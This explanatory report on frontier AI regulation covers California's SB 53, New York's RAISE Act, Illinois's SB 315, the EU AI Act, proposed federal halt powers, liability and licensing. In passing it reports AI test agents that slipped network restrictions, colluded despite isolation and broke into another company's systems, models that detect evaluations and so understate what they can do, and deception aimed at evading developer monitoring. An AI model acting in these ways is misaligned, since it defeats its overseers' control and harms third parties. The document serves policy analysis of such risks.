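# Transparency-based regulation of frontier AI and the power to halt deployment

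## What is transparency-based regulation of frontier AI?

Transparency-based regulation of frontier AI requires the companies that build the most capable AI models to document how they assess and manage severe risks, publish much of that documentation, and report dangerous incidents to a public authority. The companies still decide whether to release a model. California enacted a law of this kind in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. In 2026, members of the US Congress began proposing to add a power to halt, which would let a regulator or a court suspend or restrict a particular model that looks too dangerous.

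### Frontier models and their risks

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them on very broad data, so one model can both write software and answer questions about chemistry. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so US legislators have mostly used the amount of computing that went into training as a proxy. The California law, archived online as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on developers with revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

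Training compute is a rough proxy for a model's risk. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that no research ties 10^26 operations to catastrophic potential, and that supporters of the figure wanted a threshold that would cover the generation of models after GPT-4. The paper offers o1-mini as a counterexample. This small OpenAI model from 2024, which reasoned at length before answering, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold.

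Transparency-based regulation of frontier AI is aimed at very large harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Scams, bias and breaches of privacy, for which there is much stronger evidence of harm, are left to other laws.

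There are two reasons to assess such risks before release, even though nobody has yet seen the worst of them happen. First, discovering a risk after release may be too late to help, because a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, cannot recall the copies. Second, policymakers face a problem that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls the "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report. Early rules based on thin evidence may turn out to be pointless, but waiting for strong evidence may leave no time to act if capabilities jump. The California report therefore proposes counting prediction and simulation as evidence too, since nobody needed to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive damage. Some of the evidence has since emerged. *Trust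 but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) records that models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

In its simplest form, a risk evaluation is a test whose result a developer compares with a threshold set in advance. In 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of their own subject. That result alone does not show that the model could help anyone make a weapon. OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk was whether a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, and in April 2025 the company judged from several evaluations that its models were close to reaching it. The following month Anthropic reported that it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. These models are long out of date, but the disclosure laws now require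 large developers to describe the same sequence of test, threshold and safeguard. As Bommasani and colleagues note, models can often detect that someone is evaluating them, so a test may understate what they would do in use, and better tests may not solve this problem.

In that example, the companies set the thresholds themselves and judged how close their models had come to them. A developer chooses the training data, watches capabilities appear during training, and can test versions of the model that the public never sees. Outsiders have only the finished product and whatever the company chooses to publish. Bommasani and colleagues found gaps in public information about data acquisition, security practices, testing before release and effects after it. California's legislators similarly found in SB 53 that the major developers had published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all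 of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The companies also hold much of the relevant technical knowledge, as Ziosi observes, so a regulator with full access to their files might still struggle to assess them.

### Training, internal use and public release

One way an authority could halt a model is to stop its training run, which would prevent a dangerous capability from developing. Ball and Ramakrishnan think dangerous properties, if they arise, will probably do so during training. But that is also when a model's capabilities are hardest to determine, so an official who wanted to intervene would have the least evidence.

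An authority could instead stop internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Staff may use an unreleased model to write code or do AI research, and the model may get around the company's controls even though no customer has used it. Finally, an authority could stop public release by forbidding a launch or withdrawing a model that people already use.

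In SB 53, to "deploy" a frontier model means to make it available to a third party for more than helping to develop or evaluate it. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has nearly the same definition. A company that runs a model only for its own staff has therefore not deployed it, and a legal power over "deployment" alone would not cover that use. Both texts deal with internal use in separate provisions.

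An order to withdraw a model applies only to the copies that its developer controls. If other people already have copies of the weights, the developer can stop offering the model but cannot stop them from running it.

### Four regimes, from disclosure to licensing

The weakest regime is disclosure only, and SB 53 is the model for it. A developer may train, use internally and release any model without asking anyone's permission, but it must publish a transparency report with each new model and send the state an incident report when something dangerous happens. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, their written rules for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. This last duty goes slightly beyond disclosure, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. A company that has written that it will not release a model above some threshold is legally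 bound by that promise, but it may rewrite the promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Disclosure with outside checks adds an independent verifier that examines how a developer manages risk. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists outside evaluation as a hard obligation in Illinois's SB 315. The developer still doesn't need permission to train or release a model. A bad report can embarrass the company and may give a prosecutor evidence, but the model stays available.

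Under a disclosure regime with a power to halt, developers can lawfully train, internally use and release models until someone intervenes. The FRONTIER Act would create such a regime at the federal level. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also require the largest developers to hire independent verifiers, so one law can combine this regime with independent verification.

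Licensing reverses the starting point. A developer may not release a model until a regulator approves it, and a strict version could require approval for training too. The idea is not exotic, nor always hostile to industry; CSIS recalls that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. The difference from a power to halt is plainest when the regulator is slow or unsure. With licensing, hesitation keeps a harmless model off the market. With a power to halt, it leaves a dangerous one on. (The "licences" in the FRONTIER Act are for verifiers, not for models.)

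### From voluntary promises to the first laws

Companies promised to hold back dangerous models before any US statute required them to. In July 2023 the Biden administration secured voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) commits them to testing their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to reporting publicly on capabilities and limitations. It sets no threshold at which a company would have to stop.

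At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the commitments in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company was to publish a safety framework, set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. Each company set its own thresholds, though with outside input, and nobody could penalize it for crossing them.

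California came close to making the promise compulsory that same year. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have required a developer, before training began, to adopt a written safety protocol and build in the ability to shut the model down fully, including any training. It would also have required yearly outside audits from 2026. Its central clause would have barred a developer from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm" such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

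SB 1047 let developers judge risks themselves, without a licence or other approval, but the state's Attorney General could go to court if a judgement looked wrong. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) explained that a court could then act before any harm occurred, for example by making a developer reduce a risk before it continued to distribute the model. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, the bill never required proof that no use of a model could end in catastrophe, although critics described it that way. Even the earlier standard of "reasonable assurance" expressly did not mean certainty, and the final amendments replaced it with "reasonable care".

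Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller specialized models could be as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. Senator Wiener replied in a statement from his office that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable" and that the veto left companies with no binding restrictions from US policymakers.

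Newsom had a point when he objected to regulating models by size, as o1-mini shows. But that objection cannot have been the decisive reason for his veto, because the law he signed exactly a year later uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, with a yearly review of the definition. The new law dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown requirement and the compulsory audits.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Newsom had requested from a group of academics and policy experts, came between the two, in June 2025. Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill. They argued for a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information about their systems and practices, whistleblowers and outside evaluators get legal protection, and a reporting system collects adverse events after release. Much of the appeal of this approach was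 that it addressed the evidence dilemma, because such rules produce the information a later legislature would need to decide whether stronger ones are justified.

California's SB 53 followed in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. CSIS found that none of the newer bills it examined in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contained a shutdown requirement, and that legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act before they were signed. By early 2026, it would have been reasonable to conclude that American lawmakers had abandoned the power to halt deployment.

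It revived within months, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April 2026. The model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House, which had firmly favored deregulation until then, briefly considered having the government review such models before release. In June it settled for a voluntary scheme, set out in an executive order, but on 12 June the government also used export controls to bar non-US citizens from Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable.

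Congress took up the question in July, after a cyber incident that *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported as "unprecedented". On 23 July, two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day.

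By September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block a release and let the company challenge the decision in federal court, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. They had published no text, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive and President Trump still opposed regulation. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that went further than any licensing scheme. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet department to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

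## Why combine disclosure with a power to halt?

The bills that Congress took up in 2026 would combine disclosure rules much like California's with a power to halt deployment. The argument for combining them is that developers hold most of the evidence about what their models can do. Testing methods change too fast for legislators to write lasting technical standards, so they do better to make developers document their own methods and results. Outsiders can then test what the companies claim. But a report that a model is gravely dangerous prevents no harm unless someone has the authority to act on it, and an official who uses that authority without evidence acts arbitrarily.

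None of these steps is silly, but several are weaker than they look.

### Who holds the evidence

Bommasani and colleagues are surely right that developers have the fullest information about their own models. They cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which predates the disclosure laws and scores major developers on how much they tell the public. The average score was 47% for risks, 31% for the measures taken against them and 15% for effects after release.

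A developer can hold evidence of a problem without understanding it, though. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around their network restrictions and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026). A law that required OpenAI to disclose only its own conclusions would have produced very little in May. The case for combining disclosure with a power to halt therefore depends on evidence from outside evaluators and reports from victims, as well as the developer's own documents.

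Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) warned against rigid government standards because evaluation methods become outdated within months. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, later wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic had met this problem in its own voluntary rules. Under a fixed list of requirements, he wrote, a company may well devote 95% of its compliance effort to items that hardly matter, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. A legislature can't rewrite its rules as easily as a company can, which is a good reason to require developers to describe their methods instead of prescribing those methods in law.

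Whoever has the power to halt a model has to decide how much danger is too much. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Daniel Lyons (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute doubts that any government program could certify a model as safe. He writes that a drug's chemical properties are fixed, whereas even developers with full access to a language model cannot predict all of its failures. This counts more against approval than against a power to halt, because an official needs evidence of only one particular dangerous capability to halt a model, but needs some assurance that it has none to approve it.

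Published documents help outsiders only if somebody independent can check them. Bommasani and colleagues base this "trust but verify" reasoning largely on the tobacco and oil industries. In the 1950s, outside researchers published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Cigarette manufacturers' own research confirmed it, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming quite accurately while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. Without accusing AI developers of similar motives, Bommasani and colleagues argue that the company with the best information also has a commercial interest in how others interpret it, so a law should use the company's expertise but have someone else validate the results.

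### When nobody may act on it

In 1964 the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer. Although the evidence was now public and official, the first regulation, in 1966, only required a one-line warning on the packet that smoking "may be hazardous".

Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most frontier AI laboratories, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They distinguish answerability, which requires someone to explain a decision, from accountability, which also requires that the explanation can lead to a correction or a sanction. Perez found that only seven of forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam contained binding requirements about stopping a system. The US state laws imposed duties to report, assess or disclose.

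Perez also had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal or institutional authority. For physical harms and for agents, which carry out tasks on their own, it was mostly the technical means. This suggests that a statute alone may not be enough to deal with loss of control and autonomous cyberattacks, which involve agents, because an order to stop an agent is useless if its developer has not kept a way to stop it.

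Disclosure rules can still prevent some harm. SB 53 holds large developers to their own safety frameworks, and damaging disclosures can influence customers and courts. A developer may also hold back a model voluntarily. Lyons points out that no law required Anthropic to restrict Mythos to a small group of defenders, and that decision is the best evidence for his position.

However, it is one decision by one company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined a developer's promise to "pause development when necessary" and found that it did not specify what would trigger a pause. Competition also makes such promises hard to keep. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. The case for a power to halt therefore depends on some developers seeing the danger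 and releasing anyway, and nobody knows how common that would be.

The remaining claim is that a power used without evidence is arbitrary. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, it disclosed no specific national-security finding. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, notes that the order followed a tip from another company about a way around Fable's guardrails, and that officials had not found Fable riskier than other models in any systematic evaluation. They did not restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although Sexton considers it similarly capable. The order may have been justified, but outsiders couldn't tell, and neither could the next developer to face one. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

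Officials can get evidence without disclosure rules, from intelligence agencies or, as in this case, from a competitor. The rules add a comparable record for every covered model, so a court or journalist can ask why the government stopped one model and not another.

### An illustrative calculation

The test and the power depend on each other, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a new model has a 0.5% chance of causing $100 billion in harm, and a halt would avert the harm completely but cost $2 billion in lost benefits.

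Without further evidence, the expected loss from releasing the model is 0.5% of $100 billion, or $0.5 billion. Halting it costs $2 billion, so a regulator with full power to halt the model but no evidence should not halt it.

If a documented test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, then out of 1,000 such releases it flags 4 of the 5 dangerous models and about 50 of the 995 safe ones. A flagged model therefore has about a 7.4% chance of being dangerous, and releasing it carries an expected loss of $7.4 billion, so halting costs less. For a model that passes, the risk falls to about 0.1%, and release clearly costs less.

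If the regulator halts every flagged model, it halts about 5.4% of releases. Each halt costs $2 billion, so the average cost is $0.11 billion per release. The dangerous models that the test misses add another $0.10 billion.

| Expected cost per release | Nobody may halt | A regulator may halt |
|---|---|---|
| No test | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Documented test | $0.5 billion | about $0.21 billion |

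The saving of about $0.29 billion requires both the test and the power to halt, as well as some favorable assumptions. In the table, developers release flagged models unless someone stops them; if they always held back, as Anthropic did with Mythos, the power would add nothing. The test must also be reasonably accurate, because halting is worthwhile only when the chance of disaster is above 2%, the cost of a halt divided by the harm. If the test wrongly flagged 20% of safe models, the chance of disaster after a flag would fall just below 2%. If a halt averted only half of the harm, perhaps because copies of the weights had already spread, the expected cost would be about $0.41 billion and two-thirds of the saving would disappear.

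About 93% of the flagged models would have been safe, because dangerous models are so rare in the example that even a small error rate on safe ones produces many more flags than the dangerous models do. A working test can produce this result, but officials would halt about 50 harmless models to catch 4 dangerous ones, and the harm from such false alarms is among the strongest objections to a power to halt.

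### Anthropic's change of mind

In July 2025 Anthropic thought disclosure was enough for the time being. Its proposal would have required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a system card for each model, and to certify that they were following the framework. Lying about this would have been illegal, but the proposal gave no official the power to block a release. Anthropic wrote that views differed on whether and when models could pose catastrophic risks, and that disclosure could help policymakers decide whether further regulation was warranted. It endorsed SB 53 partly because the bill gave developers flexibility in how they carried out their safety measures.

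By June 2026, Anthropic wanted more than transparency. Amodei argued that the earlier position had been right for its time because legislation written in 2023 or 2024 might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. But after Mythos, transparency alone was "no longer sufficient", according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company summary with the same title as Amodei's essay. Amodei now wanted "more serious and binding regulation", modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, including the power to block or reverse a release.

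The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) first proposes more disclosure. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Every six months they would publish a risk report detailed enough for a reader to reach roughly the same conclusion as someone with full access to the company's information. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report and publish a review.

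The Framework sets out how a government agency might use those documents. The agency could act if the required documents were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or if the evaluator got too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The remedies range from fines, to a ban on releasing further models until the company corrects the violation, to restrictions on models already in use. Possible limits on the agency include requiring it to go to court for any remedy and barring it from acting on its own assessment of risk.

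With that last rule in place, only the disclosure system could trigger a halt. The agency could not order one on the basis of a phone call, but it also could not act if the developer and its evaluator both missed a danger that the government knew about. The rule would also give the developer a reason to word its risk assessment carefully, which might make the assessment less candid.

Amodei's essay is firmer than the Framework. He writes that government should have the power to block deployment, while the Framework offers several options, allows that there is "much room for debate", and suggests that policymakers could begin with something lighter. The comparison with aviation doesn't quite fit either. Aviation uses licensing, so an airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA has certified its design. Under the Framework, a developer that has done its testing and paperwork may release a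 model without waiting for approval. Anthropic turned the proposal into a draft bill in October.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing. Large developers can bear compliance costs more easily than new ones, although the revenue and spending thresholds would exempt most startups. Suspicion about the company's motives is reasonable, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

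Others have not endorsed a power to halt. Lyons would rely on companies to police themselves and on lawsuits to punish any harms that occur. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) prefers that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models, collaborate with companies. Even supporters of SB 53 tend to treat it as a beginning. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and twelve co-authors, calls it a critical first step that should not be the final chapter. Much of the disagreement is about how quickly Congress can act. Waiting for evidence makes sense if Congress can pass a law once the evidence arrives, but Amodei thinks that Congress may need several years and that AI could change beyond recognition in the meantime.

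### Liability instead of a regulator

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) that lawsuits should be the main way to govern AI. His argument is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. If developers had to pay for the harm they cause whether or not they were careless (strict liability), they would look for the cheapest ways to reduce it, including ways that no regulator has thought of. Regulators know less about the technology than the laboratories do and have to write rules before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury decides after it has learned how the system failed. Harvard College (2026) advertised a February 2026 talk in which Weil would again defend this view.

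The obvious objection is that no company can pay for a catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether frontier developers could survive a judgment of about $20 billion, all or most of which insurers could feasibly cover. In the calculation above, a flagged model has a 7.4% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. If the developer and its insurers can pay only $20 billion, the developer's expected bill is about $1.5 billion. A developer that would also bear the $2 billion cost of a halt will therefore release the model. Liability alone would stop the release only if the developer had more than about $27 billion to lose, which the largest companies may have and others don't.

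Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses. He imagines an AI system that deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, in which each suffers $100,000 of harm. If deploying the system also carried a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk would be $2 billion. Weil would have the developer pay that amount in punitive damages, $20 million to each victim, on top of compensation. He concedes that courts normally require malice or recklessness for such awards and dislike very large multiples of the actual damage. He also concedes that the scheme fails if near misses are unlikely to occur before the catastrophe.

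His remaining safeguard is compulsory insurance that scales with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy a model unless it found affordable cover or raised enough capital to insure itself. This would in effect give insurers and investors the power to halt deployment, and they would want to see much the same test results as a regulator.

Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who gave tort law a smaller role. Their Lawfare article explained that developers already face claims if their negligence causes physical harm or property damage. Dean Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), thinks liability suits many ordinary AI harms but works least well for governing frontier development, where proposals would hold a developer responsible for what its customers do. *Catastrophic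 Liability* (2025) also gives disclosure a role in liability. US courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, so the paper argues that even voluntary safety standards already carry legal force. Liability can therefore supplement disclosure and a power to halt. To replace them, it would need developers that can pay for the damage and smaller disasters that give warning of larger ones.

### Licensing instead of a power to halt

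Mike Sexton, at the think tank Third Way, thinks the pairing leaves out the most important decision. He wants an independent evaluation of every frontier model before launch, and no public release for a model that fails. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, from the campaign group ControlAI, goes much further. It proposes licences for training runs above 10^25 operations, for large data centers and for applications built on licensed models, and a board that could order shutdowns. It would also forbid AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. That would disrupt existing practice, since, according to Amodei, models already write most of the code at major AI companies.

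Licensing has its own difficulties. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell concluded that simple drug-style approval would fit frontier AI badly. Carpenter's summary of the paper cites, among other reasons, the difficulty of defining the regulated product and deep uncertainty about the harms. Sexton himself admits that the Food and Drug Administration can take years to decide while new models arrive every few months, and that giving an agency authority over releases invites interference from the White House.

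Whether untested models should be released or held back by default depends heavily on how dangerous they are likely to be. In the calculation, an untested model had a 0.5% chance of causing disaster, so releasing by default had the lower expected loss. Above 2%, holding back every untested model would have a lower expected loss than releasing them all. People who share ControlAI's view that advanced AI threatens human extinction will want models held back by default.

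Sexton's criticism of the FRONTIER Act doesn't depend on such estimates. Under the bill, an independent verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must report it within 72 hours, and the Secretary of Commerce may then suspend the model. But nobody has to decide before a launch whether to block the model. The saving in the calculation depends on someone reading every flag and acting on it in time, and officials may neglect a power they aren't required to use. A law could meet much of this objection without licensing by requiring a reasoned decision on every flagged model by a fixed date and leaving release lawful in all other cases.

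## What must developers document and disclose?

A regulator with the power to halt a model would get much of its evidence from documents the law already requires. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025.

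The three state laws are very similar. New York's legislature passed its own version in 2025, then replaced much of it with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Illinois also borrowed heavily from California. Each law requires a safety framework, a transparency report, confidential summaries of the risks of internal use, and incident reports. The EU rules call for similar but far more detailed documents, mainly for the regulator.

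### Which developers the laws cover

All three state laws use California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. A company comes under these laws as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to exceed the computing threshold. Only a handful of models exceed that threshold today, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The developer's location makes little difference, because a model operates in New York if people use it there.

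Smaller frontier developers must publish a short transparency report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars and earned very little could train a frontier model, conceal a serious incident and face no fine under any of these laws.

The EU threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. The law presumes that a model above it poses "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission. The Commission can also designate smaller models. CSIS notes that the EU rules cover societal harms such as large-scale manipulation, which the state laws leave out. The experts who led the drafting of the relevant part of the EU's code of practice assumed it would bind only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future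 of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Presumed over 10^25 operations; smaller ones by designation |
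| Heavier duties | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million | No revenue test |
| Incident report due | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by severity |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
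| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |

### The safety framework

SB 53, in the copy archived by AGORA, requires only large developers to have a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover the security of unreleased weights, incident response, the use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model will get around the developer's oversight.

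None of the three laws fixes a threshold. One company could draw its line where a model helps a novice make a known pathogen, another where it helps an expert make a new one, and both would comply. The duty to describe the use of outside assessors is just as loose. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it a self-described policy commitment in California and New York, where a company doesn't have to hire an auditor. (Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028.)

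California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A page of generalities might therefore satisfy California's law but not New York's. Ziosi lists the level of detail among the choices California still has to make in implementing its law.

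The AI Act describes these duties only briefly. Article 55, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires developers to evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the models from attackers. A Code of Practice contains the detail. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A developer that doesn't follow it must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same duties.

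The Code's Safety and Security chapter makes it harder to write an empty framework. For the main risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. It must also explain why staying within those tiers keeps the risk acceptable, leave a safety margin for errors in testing, and estimate when a future model will exceed the highest tier reached so far. The whole framework must be "state-of-the-art", so the regulator can judge it against an outside standard.

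Unlike the state laws, the chapter also lets a signatory proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, the signatory must reduce them first and, where necessary, withhold, restrict or withdraw the model. The signatory makes that determination using criteria it wrote, but it must give the regulator its reasons.

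### The transparency report

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A small developer's report need only include basic information, little of it about safety: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use.

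Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took to follow their framework. A system card can contain all of this, so companies that already publish one don't need a second document. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable.

A company may publish the report on the day of release, so outsiders have no guaranteed chance to read it and object beforehand. A summary is also hard to check. If a company writes that its model gave "limited" help with a biological task, a reader can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge, refused to answer, or faced a badly designed test.

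The EU equivalent, the Model Report, addresses some of these problems. It contains all relevant evaluation results, a description of how the developer ran and scored each evaluation, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. The developer must also justify its view that the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. These conditions are especially useful to regulators, who can watch for them after release.

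Developers must send the report to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer may send a shorter interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. For its most capable models, a developer must normally update the report every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model is about to replace the current one.

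### Reports on internal use

Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that developers often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were copies of an unreleased research model. OpenAI had turned off their usual cyber safeguards to test them. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and worked together to reach the internet.

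A transparency report would not have covered that model, because OpenAI had not deployed it. The state laws partly fill this gap by requiring large developers to send the state a confidential summary, every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. In California, the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services. A developer can choose a different "reasonable schedule" in California by notifying the office, but in New York the state must agree to the change.

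Developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment", so how much the state learns depends on how often they assess their models. Their safety frameworks must describe how they assess internal use, but no statute specifies how often or how thoroughly they must do so.

The safety framework under the EU Code covers internal use, and a Model Report must describe how the company has used the model to develop or oversee other models. But the Model Report is due when the model reaches the market, so a company that permanently kept its best model for its own researchers would never have to report on it.

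### Incident reports

Under the state laws, a developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized access to them, only if it results in death or bodily injury. Otherwise, it does not count as a "critical safety incident." The same condition applies to loss of control of a model. A developer must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, but only once the catastrophe has occurred.

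One category of incident doesn't require anyone to get hurt. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

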